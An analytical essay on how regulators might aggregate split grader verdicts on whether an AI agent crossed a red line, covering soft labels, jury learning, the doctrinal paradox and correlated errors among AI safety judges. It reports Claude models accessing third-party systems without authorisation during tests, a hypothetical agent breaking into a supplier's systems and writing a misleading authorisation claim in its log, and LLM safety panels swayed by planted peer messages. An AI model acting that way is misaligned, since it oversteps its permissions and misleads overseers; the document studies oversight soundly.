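Soft labels are useful for training an AI model to assess logs. Training usually penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. With a majority label of yes, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the model's probability of yes, so the model does best by being certain. With a soft label of 0.57, the penalty is −0.57 ln p − 0.43 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.57. A model that gave a probability of 99 percent would receive a penalty of about 1.99, compared with 0.68 for one that gave 57 percent.

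For the regulator's decision, the figure is much less precise than it appears. If the seven were a random sample of qualified graders, the share of all such graders who would say yes could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers stabilized only with about 15 workers per sentence, although their workers chose among many more than two answers.

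A second method models each grader separately. Muhumuza and colleagues used one shared network with a separate final layer for each of 106 graders who had labelled at least 50 posts. With models like these, a regulator could find that one grader of the agent's log says no whenever the only damage is financial, or predict how an absent grader would have voted. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) develops readable models of the implicit rules each grader follows. But the regulator would need dozens of earlier judgments from every grader, and real breaches are probably too rare to supply them.

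Whether to train on soft labels or model individual graders depends on what the user wants to predict. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how sentences connect, found that models trained on soft labels best predicted how a group would divide, while models of individual graders best predicted individuals' judgments.

Neither soft labels nor modelling individual graders makes models much more accurate on disputed cases. In the HateXplain study, a model trained on majority labels correctly labelled 80.1 percent of undisputed posts and 57.9 percent of disputed ones. Soft labels gave almost the same figures, while the models of individual graders fell to 54.5 percent on disputed posts. When these grader models mislabelled posts on the border between offence and hatred, however, their average confidence was 0.495, compared with 0.710 for the model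 trained on majority labels. Measuring accuracy requires one right label per post, so this test may be unfair to methods designed to preserve disagreement.

Jury learning goes further, by having the user state whose views should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built it for toxic comments, using 107,620 comments that five people each had rated. It works in four steps:

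- The user allots the seats on a jury, for instance six to women and six to men.
- The system draws people with those traits from the dataset and predicts how each would rate the new comment.
- It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the verdict of the median jury.
- It reports how that jury voted, how many of the sampled juries agreed and the smallest change of seats that would have reversed the verdict.

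Individuals' own records improved the predictions more than their groups did. On a scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary model missed each person's rating by 0.90 on average. Adding the person's group reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their own record reduced it to 0.61. This fits the *PluriHarms* result that background traits explain little.

Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse changed an average of 13.6 percent of an ordinary model's verdicts, mostly on comments that had divided the original graders. The study did not run jury learning with the original mix of graders for comparison, so some of those changes may have come from the different model rather than the choice of jurors.

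Suppose a regulator had such a system for AI agents, and it predicted that 80 percent of small-business owners and 30 percent of AI developers would say the agent crossed the line. The verdict would then depend on how the regulator allotted the seven seats.

| Business owners | AI developers | Sampled juries that find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 71% |
| 3 | 4 | 53% |
| 2 | 5 | 36% |

Moving one seat from an owner to a developer can reverse the finding. An ordinary panel is just as sensitive to its membership, but nobody sees that sensitivity. Jury learning makes the choice of jurors visible, but also easy to abuse, because a regulator who has read the log can try different juries until one gives the desired answer. Gordon and colleagues recognise that a user could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it.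 For a red line, the regulator should also decide the composition before the case arises. It can then fill the seats with real people, because a company facing a severe penalty should be judged by people's actual votes rather than a prediction of them.

### A ban cannot be 57 percent breached

The main objection to the fourth position is that a regulator needs a yes or no, and a soft label does not provide one. Gordon and colleagues accept that many tasks need a single decision, so their system, jury learning, ends with a verdict. In that respect it is another way to count votes, though with more care in choosing the voters.

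One reply is to make a finding and publish the split with it, as many appeal courts do with dissenting opinions. The regulator could announce a breach by 4 votes to 3, and explain that all seven graders agreed that the agent used the supplier's password but three did not consider nine hours without orders to be serious damage. This is more useful than "57 percent" because the company learns what to contest on appeal and the drafters learn which words to clarify. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before they begin rating. If the seven graders did so, readers could check whether the votes followed those outlooks.

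If the regulator publishes the graders' reasons, a company that loses 4 to 3 will quote the dissent, and graders whose names appear may come under pressure from employers or governments. The regulator can leave out the names. Publishing the reasons preserves the information in the disagreement, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the regulator still needs a quota.

Another reply is to let the split determine the remedy, for instance by restricting the agent after four yes votes and shutting it down after six. Jafari and colleagues propose something similar for AI systems in use, where strong disagreement among experts would trigger more cautious behaviour or human review. Basing the remedy on the split makes sense for precautions, which protect people while the facts are in doubt. It makes less sense for fines, which should depend on the damage rather than the vote.

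The remedy would also depend heavily on which graders happened to be chosen. Suppose 60 percent of qualified graders would say yes. A random panel of seven would then produce fewer than four yes votes 29 percent of the time, four or five 55 percent of the time, and six or seven 16 percent of the time. The same conduct could therefore lead to no action, a restriction or a shutdown.

A third reply is to require agreement across groups. Gordon and colleagues mention two-chamber legislatures as a protection against majority domination. A panel could similarly have four seats for security specialists and three for people who run businesses, and make a finding only if most of each group votes yes. A finding would then need yes votes from at least three specialists and two business people, so a 4 to 3 vote could never produce one.

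The two-group rule protects dissenters, but it misses more breaches. If the graders err independently and each catches 80 percent of breaches, the rule misses about 27 percent of them, compared with about 3 percent for a simple majority. If each grader also has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the rule cuts false findings from about 0.3 percent of harmless cases to 0.01 percent. The rule also protects only dissenters who oppose a finding. Business people who think the damage was serious can't secure a finding without the specialists, but they can block one that the specialists support.

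The regulator would also have to choose the groups. Age, sex and politics look like poor choices because such traits explained little of the variance in *PluriHarms*. Professional outlook seems more promising after the psychiatrists' study, but Jafari and colleagues found those three outlooks only by interviewing people who shared a profession and had trained in the same country. A regulator who gave psychiatrists a single block of seats would treat all three outlooks as one group.

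## Whether graders differ over the facts, the rule or values

The Dawid-Skene model and expert adjudication both assume that every case has a right answer. Defenders of the fourth position deny this, and for the question "was it harmful?" they are often right. Two people can agree about every event in the agent's log and still disagree about how bad it is that a firm lost a day's orders. No further fact about the log would show that either is wrong.

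Whether an AI agent crossed a red line is a narrower question than how much harm it did. A driver who does 70 where the limit is 60 has broken the limit even if the road was empty, because the limit applies to speed, not danger. A ban on AI conduct can work the same way. Graders who disagree about how harmful a break-in was may still agree that it was a break-in, and a grader who thinks the ban is foolish can honestly report that the agent broke it.

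An AI model can pose little risk and still cross a threshold its developer has set, so asking only how dangerous it is can miss the crossing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

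### "Serious damage" and other hard cases

Damage is harder to measure than speed. A supplier whose website loads slowly for a minute has clearly not suffered serious damage, and a hospital that permanently loses its patients' records clearly has. Nine hours without orders falls between the two. If the drafters set no threshold and no earlier decision covers such an outage, the text may not settle whether the damage was serious. In that case, a panel that votes 4 to 3 is making a new rule, even if its members think they are applying the existing one.

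That concedes something to the fourth position, but much less than Aroyo and Welty's claim that all truth outside mathematics is relative. The concession applies only where the wording leaves a gap, and the drafters can narrow the gap in advance by naming a number of hours. They could also tell panels to treat borderline damage as not serious, much as criminal courts in many countries read an unclear ban in the defendant's favour. If nine hours is borderline, the right answer under that default is that the agent did not cross the line.

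A numeric threshold creates hard cases of its own. Suppose a six-hour outage counts as serious, and the ordering service is down for five hours and then runs at half speed for another four. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) points out that even experts find it hard to write guidelines that cover every edge case. But a dispute over how to count half-speed service is much smaller than one over the word "serious", and it will come up in fewer cases.

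"Breaking into" can be just as unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real third parties' systems without authorisation. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been assured that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Graders who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether Claude broke into the systems, because the phrase could mean entering without the owner's permission, which Claude did in all four incidents, or doing so knowingly, which depends on what Claude believed.

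The drafters could settle the meaning by adding a clause such as "whether or not the system believes the computers are real". Graders would then also not have to determine what the model believed, which is much harder to establish than what commands it issued.

One objection is that every such clarification quietly builds in somebody's values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* makes this point with the example of a policy that asks AI systems to encourage freedom, equality and brotherhood. Nobody can make that policy precise without choosing whose understanding of the words should prevail. Setting a threshold at six hours rather than two days also involves a choice of values, because it favours suppliers over AI companies.

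The objection is correct, but it applies more to the drafters than to the graders. Companies can plan for a six-hour threshold, and critics can campaign against it, if governments choose it openly before any case arises. If seven graders choose the threshold while reading a log, the standard depends on who sits on the panel. Graders can apply a threshold without sharing the values behind it, and the close agreement among the three chemical and biological safety experts suggests that a detailed guide helps a lot, even with dangerous material.

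### Having the same graders judge again

A regulator needs to know whether graders split because someone missed a line in the log, which calls for a second look, or because the rule is unclear and needs better wording. The seven answers don't show which, so the regulator has to collect more information.

The easiest way to tell random disagreement from systematic disagreement is to have the same graders judge the same log again. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between the two: random variation occurs whenever people label things, while systematic disagreement is caused by features of the case or of the graders. Graders should often change their answers on a second reading if the disagreement is random, and mostly repeat them if it is systematic.

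Suppose the seven graders split only because each makes a random slip 30 percent of the time. If they graded the case again, each would have a 58 percent chance of repeating their first answer (0.7² + 0.3²), so about three of the seven should change their answers. The chance that nobody changes is only about 2 percent, so if all seven repeat themselves, random slips are a poor explanation of the split.

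Graders who give the same answer twice may still be mistaken. A grader who always skims long logs can miss the same line both times, and *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) notes that people with individual biases make consistent errors. It also cites research showing that graders come to interpret guidelines differently as they work through a task, so a changed answer may come from experience with the rule rather than chance. The regulator can reduce this effect by having the graders practise before the first reading. It can also wait some weeks and mix the log in with others for the second reading, so that graders don't just remember their answers.

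### Changing the rule and discussing the case

A second test changes the rule and keeps the log the same. The regulator asks all seven graders whether the agent would have crossed the line if any outage over six hours counted as serious damage, and whether it would have done so if only an outage over 24 hours counted. If all seven say yes to the first question and no to the second, they agree about the facts and split because they had different thresholds in mind. If some still say no at six hours, they must be disputing something else, such as whether the changed settings caused the outage. The answers aren't binding, so the regulator can learn from them without rewriting the rule after the agent has acted.

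This test can't separate an unclear rule from a clash of values, because stating a threshold removes both kinds of dispute. The difference matters fairly little for the finding itself, since somebody with authority has to set the threshold either way, but it matters more for deciding who that should be. A technical committee can fix careless wording, but if graders would object to any threshold other than their own, the choice is political and governments should make it.

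Better wording doesn't always resolve disagreements between graders. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites a project on labelling text and images in which neither better guidelines nor quality control could simply resolve ambiguous cases. It also cites research on labelling parts of speech, where most disagreements concerned cases that are debatable in linguistic theory. The drafters of a red line can settle its wording, but that doesn't help when facts are missing. If the log doesn't show whether the supplier's own staff had already taken the service offline, graders would have to guess even with a perfect definition of damage.

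Discussion is better at uncovering mistakes about the facts. *Judgment Sieve* treats ambiguity and disagreement as separate problems and uses discussion to address disagreement. To use discussion as a test, the regulator should have the graders vote privately, exchange reasons and vote privately again. If graders who voted no switch to yes after a colleague points to the line with the password, the split came largely from an oversight. If the graders still disagree after a good discussion, the dispute is more likely to be about the rule or about values. This was probably the case with the psychiatrists, who kept their outlooks through 90 minutes of joint practice.

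Neither outcome is conclusive, because graders sometimes give in when they are tired of arguing, and a dispute may survive only because the discussion was bad. *Judgment Sieve* says that its simple form of discussion may work less well than one designed for the task. The regulator can learn more by asking each grader who switches what changed their mind. An answer like "I hadn't seen the line with the password" is evidence that the grader corrected a mistake, while "The others seemed very sure" is evidence that they gave in to pressure.

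### Modelling each grader's unwritten rules

Asking people for their reasons has a weakness, because they often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore try to infer each grader's rules from the labels alone. They call the result an annotator policy model. It works in three steps:

- An AI model reads a safety dataset and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as ammunition.
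- Software marks which concepts appear in each text, on average about ten. The marks record only what is there, such as a mention of a weapon, and not whether it is harmful.
- A simple model learns which concepts lead a given grader to answer "unsafe".

The simple model comes in two versions. One gives each concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions both A and B" and predicts "unsafe" when a text triggers any of them. Both treat a text as safe unless something in it suggests otherwise. Because every grader's model uses the same concepts, a researcher can compare two graders by listing the rules that only one of them follows.

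Oesterling and colleagues first tested this on five AI graders, any two of which disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of items. The abstract puts the models' accuracy above 80 percent, but the detailed results are a little weaker. Across two datasets and both versions, the models correctly predicted 71 to 83 percent of the AI graders' labels, and only 5 of the 20 figures exceed 80 percent. The rule-based version recognised only 47 to 78 percent of the items that a grader had called unsafe.

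In a second, more encouraging check, the researchers told one AI grader to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, then fitted models to their labels. The models showed the difference clearly, with drug concepts distinguishing the first grader and weapon concepts the second, though real graders rarely differ so neatly.

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human graders, using the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES and labels from all 123 graders. They compared each grader's rules with rules learned from the safety experts' labels. Some graders had marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the chatbot had responded safely. The researchers count this as a misreading of the instructions, which asked only about the chatbot's response. Other graders objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user or asked follow-up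 questions about a harmful topic. The experts had called those responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so the researchers attribute these disagreements to the policy's wording.

All three groups saw danger where the experts saw none. The models could find the rule each group followed, but someone had to read the instructions to decide which disagreements with the experts were mistakes. A regulator using this method would still need a person to make that judgment, and would have to be careful not to treat every disagreement with its own experts as a misreading.

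Oesterling and colleagues also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the response unsafe, while older graders were more likely to accept it. In another, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Graders with college degrees considered this unsafe, but those with a high-school education or less did not. The researchers do not claim that age or education caused these differences, and they warn against predicting any individual's view from them.

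They also accept that the models show what graders disagree about but not why. The millennials may value correct information more, or they may think flat-Earth beliefs do more damage, which is partly a factual matter. For the seven graders, a policy model could show that one of them never says yes when the only loss is financial. The regulator would still have to ask whether that grader reads "damage" as physical damage or thinks money matters less.

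### Splitting the rule into elements

A more direct way to find the source of a dispute is to divide the red line into elements, the separate conditions that must all hold for a breach, and have the graders judge each one. The ban in the example has at least two elements: the agent entered a third party's computers without authorisation, and it caused serious damage. If all seven graders agree that the entry was unauthorised but only four agree that the damage was serious, the dispute is about the damage.

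The answers can also produce a contradiction. In a variant of the example, two graders think the company's contract with the supplier allowed such tests, and two others think the damage was not serious.

| Graders | Unauthorised entry? | Serious damage? | Line crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
| Two | No | Yes | No |
| **Votes** | **5 to 2** | **5 to 2** | **3 to 4** |

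A clear majority accepts each element, which implies that the agent crossed the line, but a majority also says that it did not. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly, because five people accept the entry and five accept the damage, but only three accept both.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, call this the doctrinal paradox, which they discovered while studying courts with several judges. In their standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract and the third accepts only the breach. The defendant loses 2 to 1 on each issue if the court votes on the issues separately, but wins 2 to 1 if it votes directly on liability.

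With more elements, each one can win a majority even though every grader rejects the conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each worker accepts two of the three premises needed to justify the sacrifice and doubts a different one, so every premise has a majority but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. The same could happen to the seven graders if the ban also required that the entry caused the damage. If two of them reject the entry, two others the damage and the remaining three the causal link, the elements pass by 5 to 2, 5 to 2 and 4 to 3, and a panel that voted on elements would find a breach that none of its members believes occurred.

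### Why no voting rule avoids the conflict

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority vote. They ask for a rule that turns the members' answers on several connected statements into a set of answers for the group. The group's answers should be complete (it accepts each statement or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The rule should also meet three conditions:

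- It works for every combination of answers, provided that each member's own answers are complete, consistent and deductively closed (universal domain).
- Swapping two members' answers changes nothing (anonymity).
- It treats all statements alike, so two statements accepted by the same people get the same result (systematicity).

No rule can do all this for a group of two or more if the statements include two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

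Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of yes votes matters, and that the same numbers must be enough for every statement. When a panel of seven graders splits 4 to 3 on whether the agent crossed the line, exactly one side must prevail, so either four votes are enough and three are not, or the reverse.

Suppose four votes are enough to pass. Four graders accept the entry and four accept the damage, but only three accept both. Each element then passes separately but the two together fail, which is the same paradox again.

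Now suppose three votes are enough to pass a statement and four are not. If three graders accept only the entry and three others accept only the damage, both elements pass, so the conjunction must pass too, although nobody voted for it. Zero votes are therefore enough. Seven can't be enough as well, because then a statement that everyone rejects would pass along with its denial. But if all seven graders accept the entry and three of them accept the damage, the conjunction passes with three votes while the entry fails with seven. The panel would conclude that the agent broke in and caused damage, but also that it did not break in. With an even number of graders, a contradiction arises sooner, because a tied vote gives a statement and its denial the same support.

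Any workable procedure therefore gives something up. Several of the options List and Pettit consider match positions people already hold about split panels. Letting one expert decide gives up anonymity. Voting only on the elements and deducing the verdict from them gives up systematicity, because the panel no longer settles every statement in the same way.

Another option is to hope that the troublesome combinations never arise. They can't arise if the graders can be ordered from left to right so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. This would happen if everyone agreed about the entry and differed only in how strictly they judged damage. The majority then matches the middle grader on every statement, and since that person is consistent, so is the panel. In the variant, no such order exists. Putting the three who accept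 both elements in the middle works for each element, but the graders who reject the verdict are then on both sides of the three who accept it. A paradox is therefore a sign that the graders have at least two separate disputes.

Requiring more votes removes the contradiction but may leave the panel without an answer. With three connected statements (entry, damage and breach), the panel's answers are always consistent if each needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means at least five of seven. In the variant, entry and damage each pass with exactly five votes. But "the agent crossed the line" has three votes and "it did not" has four, so neither passes. The panel has accepted both elements of a breach but has no position on whether there was one, which is little help to a regulator who has to say yes or no.

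### Voting on elements or on the verdict

The best argument for voting on elements is that the regulator has to explain its decision. In the variant, the regulator could not coherently explain why the agent was cleared, since most graders think the agent broke in and most think it caused serious damage. A vote of 5 to 2 that nine hours is serious also gives later panels a precedent. Kornhauser and Sager describe a related argument by Pettit, who holds that a group may impose a burden on its members only if it has committed itself to the premises that justify the burden and let the members contest them.

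One advantage of voting on the verdict is that nobody receives a penalty that most of the panel thinks is undeserved. Whenever a verdict vote finds a breach, a vote on elements would find one too, because any four graders who say that the agent crossed the line have each accepted every element, which gives every element at least four votes. The reverse is not true, as the variant shows. Verdict voting therefore produces fewer false findings and more missed breaches, which matches a result by Wlodek Rabinowicz that Kornhauser and Sager report.

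The difference can be large. The table assumes that each of seven graders judges each element correctly 70 percent of the time, that all these judgments are independent, and that graders say yes to the verdict only if they accept both elements.

| What actually happened | Error | Voting on elements | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and serious damage | Missed breach | 24% | 52% |
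| Only one of the two | False finding | 11% | 4% |
| Neither | False finding | 1.6% | 0.2% |

With mediocre graders, a verdict vote misses more than half of real breaches, because a grader has to get two questions right to vote yes and does so only 49 percent of the time. Which method is more accurate overall depends on how often each situation occurs and how good the graders are.

Whether to vote on the elements or on the verdict also depends on how sure the graders are. A grader who is 70 percent sure of the entry and, on separate grounds, 70 percent sure of the damage should be only 49 percent sure of both. That grader could sensibly say yes to each element and no to the verdict. Kornhauser and Sager note that civil trials seem to require the opposite, so that someone who finds each point more likely than not must find for the plaintiff. They also show that when people are very sure of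 their noes but not of their yeses, a vote on elements can give a poor result, because it counts a hesitant yes as much as a certain no. With a different pattern of confidence, voting on elements does better, and they reject any blanket preference for either method.

Kornhauser and Sager think reasons matter least when a group is only adding up preferences. Three friends choosing a restaurant can count votes without asking whether each cares more about the food or the walk. A panel could do the same if "serious damage" were only a matter of each grader's taste. But graders applying a red line are interpreting a text they can misread, so their reasons can be corrected, and the regulator should want to see them.

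How finely the drafters divide the rule can change the verdict. Suppose they define damage as serious if it is very costly or if it exposes private data. Two graders think the outage was very costly, two others think it exposed the supplier's customer records, and three accept neither. The graders therefore find the damage serious by 4 to 3 but reject each ground by 5 to 2. Voting on each ground separately would clear the agent despite that majority, so element voting now makes a breach harder to find. Anyone who can divide the rule after seeing the graders' answers can often choose the outcome.

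Kornhauser and Sager observe that legal doctrine determines which issues count in a court. Outside courts, it is often unclear what is a reason and what is an outcome. A red line's text can serve the same purpose as doctrine if it lists the elements and specifies whether each is required or is one of several alternatives, and which vote decides.

*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) proposes a more flexible solution for judges. When a paradox appears, the court should hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent. That may suit judges who will sit together for years. On a red-line panel, though, the four graders who think the agent did not cross the line could vote for the method that clears it, and the metavote would repeat the 4 to 3 verdict vote. Fixing the method before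 the first case would be safer.

Whichever vote decides the case, the regulator should record every grader's answer on every element. It can then work out both results and see whether they conflict. If it records only the seven verdicts, it can't tell what any grader thought about the password or the outage.

### Agreement for different reasons

Graders can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about why it is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Its contents list divides the main argument into eight separate claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds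 of misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because they trusted the alignment training or the safeguards. They did not think the report's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

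The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Anthropic's first claim also concerns capabilities. Still, a vote on the separate claims, rather than only on the verdict, would show that the company and its reviewers agreed the risk was low for reasons that may not hold equally long. Good alignment training might keep a more capable successor safe too, but an argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore reach the opposite verdict on the next model without changing their minds about this one.

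## How many independent opinions a panel contains

Two graders who reach the same verdict for different reasons support it better than two who share an assumption. If two graders both believe that an agent may use any password it finds, they will misjudge the same logs, and the second vote will add almost nothing to the first. Condorcet's theorem and the Dawid-Skene model don't account for this because they assume that graders err independently.

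### The effective number of votes

A set of cases with known answers lets us measure how far graders' mistakes overlap. Each grader gets a list with a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, and we compute the correlation between two graders' lists. It is about 0 if their mistakes coincide only by chance and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. If two graders are each wrong 30 percent of the time and err independently, they are both wrong in 9 percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.391, they are both wrong in about 17 percent, so when one errs, the other also errs more than half the time.

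The effective number of votes converts the average correlation, r, into a panel size. When graders' errors are equally variable, correlation makes the variance of a panel's average error 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be for n independent graders. A panel of independent graders with the same variance would have this many members:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven graders with r at 0.391 provide the equivalent of 7/3.346, or about 2.1, independent opinions. Adding more graders of the same kind hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 2.6.

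The majority's accuracy also depends on how the overlap between graders arises, so the formula alone doesn't give it. If seven graders are each right 70 percent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 87 percent of the time. If they all give one shared answer in 39 percent of cases and judge independently in the rest, the correlation is 0.39 and the majority is right 81 percent of the time. If the same correlation arises because some logs are much harder than others for everyone, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time, barely better than one grader. This last figure assumes that the chance of a right answer varies between logs according to a beta distribution, a common choice. Under the same assumption, all seven graders would be wrong together in about 5 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for independent graders.

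### What nine AI graders added up to

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli gave the same tasks to nine AI models from seven model families. The main task, language inference, used two datasets and required deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. A third dataset asked which of two hypotheses was more plausible, and a fourth, with a separate answer key, asked which of two AI responses was better. Each had 1,000 items.

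| Task | Effective votes | Majority right | Predicted if independent | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Two AI responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The majority vote fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction on the three language tasks and 7 points short on the fourth task. All nine models were wrong about the same 51 items in the first set, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

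Hard items could cause this shortfall even if the models shared no blind spot. To account for difficulty, Kohli sorted items into three groups by how much the hundred people had disagreed, estimated each model's error rates within each group, and simulated independent votes at those rates. Difficulty explained only 7 percent of the shortfall in the first set, or 13.5 percent with ten groups instead of three. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement may be a poor measure of which items are hard for AI models. The cause matters to anyone trying to build better graders, but either way the panel gives a regulator about two votes' worth of information.

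Weighting the models recovered little of the loss. The Dawid-Skene method and weights based on accuracy recovered at most 11 percent, even though the accuracy weights were calculated from the answer key. A third method, which favours models whose errors overlap least, recovered 21 percent on the choice between AI responses but did worse than a plain majority vote on the choice between hypotheses.

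Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the models' answers didn't help either, and left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

A regulator that buys models from different companies may gain little independence. In the first set, models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different families, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The difference was larger in the product-labelling panel in *SynthAVE*, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 graders still provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual grader on the panel, so a panel with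 few effective votes can still be worth having.

### Whether people overlap less

In Kohli's comparison, human graders were more independent of one another than AI models were. Ten human labels per item amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. At that level of correlation, seven people would provide 3.5 to 4.7 effective votes, compared with 2.1 for seven AI models.

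But Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the hundred answers to each item, rather than using the same ten people throughout. The labels therefore represent a panel picked at random from a crowd, and the answers of seven security engineers who trained together might overlap much more. The answer key also favours people because it was their own majority answer, so most of the hundred were counted as right on every item, while all nine models could be wrong.

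Most of these tasks were language inference, and none involved reading an agent's log or deciding what counts as serious damage. The models are also well behind the best current ones. But a study of a task closer to the seven graders' job found a similar result. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI models judge whether 3,241 computer programs were correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.28, which gives 2.6 effective votes.

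AI graders can lean the same way when they judge safety. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that, on 50 items from a test of medical AI, all four AI graders were more permissive than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The evidence that they were more permissive than the other clinician was weaker. Adding AI graders did not make the panel's verdicts more valid in this small sample, which is the result we would expect if the graders were lenient about the same things.

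### One message that every grader sees

Graders can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading information before voting. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, using six open AI models and six datasets of safe and unsafe content. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message from six invented peers. The peers all gave the wrong answer in one condition and all abstained in the control condition. The panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of the six models did.

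| False alarms on harmless items | Alone | Peers abstain | Peers say "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 36.4% | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Panel majority | 21.6% | 43.0% | 100% |

One of the harmless items was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models rated it safe when they judged it alone, but unsafe after the message.

The panel's rate of missed harms rose only slightly, from 6.3 percent when the peers abstained to 7.7 percent when they wrongly called harmful items safe. The average model's rate rose much more, from 8.2 to 22.1 percent, but only one of the six models followed pushes towards "safe" at a high rate, so the majority still caught most harmful items. Overall, the models followed pushes towards "unsafe" 75 percent of the time and pushes towards "safe" 17 percent of the time. But when a single "senior reviewer" called harmful content safe, four of the six models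 deferred at least sometimes, and one did so almost every time.

The message made the panel worse by raising each model's own false-alarm rate. At those rates, six independent voters would also have flagged almost every harmless item, so a regulator who measured only the correlation between graders that had all read the message might have found nothing wrong. But when the models judged alone, their errors did overlap, and the majority flagged 21.6 percent of harmless items, compared with the 8.6 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

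Hu and Qu used scripted peers and fairly small models, so live discussion among better graders could produce different results. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini changed 8 to 20 percent of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset, while GPT-4o mini changed 78 to 95 percent. The newest of the four, GPT-5.4 mini, changed 12 to 58 percent, so newer models were not reliably harder to sway.

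Each grader should therefore read the log alone and record an answer with reasons before learning what anyone else thinks. AI graders should do this in separate sessions. The regulator should also remove any cover note that calls the case an "apparent breach", since it could sway all the graders in the same direction. Asking the models to think again afterwards is a weak substitute. In the only model where Hu and Qu could measure this reliably, an instruction to think independently reversed only 44 percent of the changed verdicts.

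After a secret vote, the graders can discuss the case and vote again, provided that the regulator keeps both counts. If a 4 to 3 vote becomes unanimous and the three graders switched only because the other four seemed confident, the second vote adds no information.

Secrecy can't protect graders from a misleading message in the evidence. Suppose the agent wrote in its log that the supplier had authorised the test. All seven graders will read that sentence, and it may sway them all. The regulator could give some of them only the commands the agent ran, without its commentary, and compare their answers with the others'.

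### How well close votes mark mistakes

A regulator who reviewed only the close votes of Shu's panel would have missed most of its errors. Of the panel's 3,241 verdicts, 525 were 4 to 3, and these were right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the rest. A close vote was therefore a good warning, but wider votes were so much more common that they contained 370 of the 569 mistakes. An adjudicator who decided every 4 to 3 case correctly would have raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4 to 88.6 percent.

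Close votes were also less reliable than the average single grader, who was right about 74 percent of the time. If the graders were independent and equally accurate, a close vote would be as reliable as a single grader. Panels probably split most often on cases that are hard for everyone, so the seven graders' 4 to 3 vote may deserve less confidence than the calculation for independent graders suggests.

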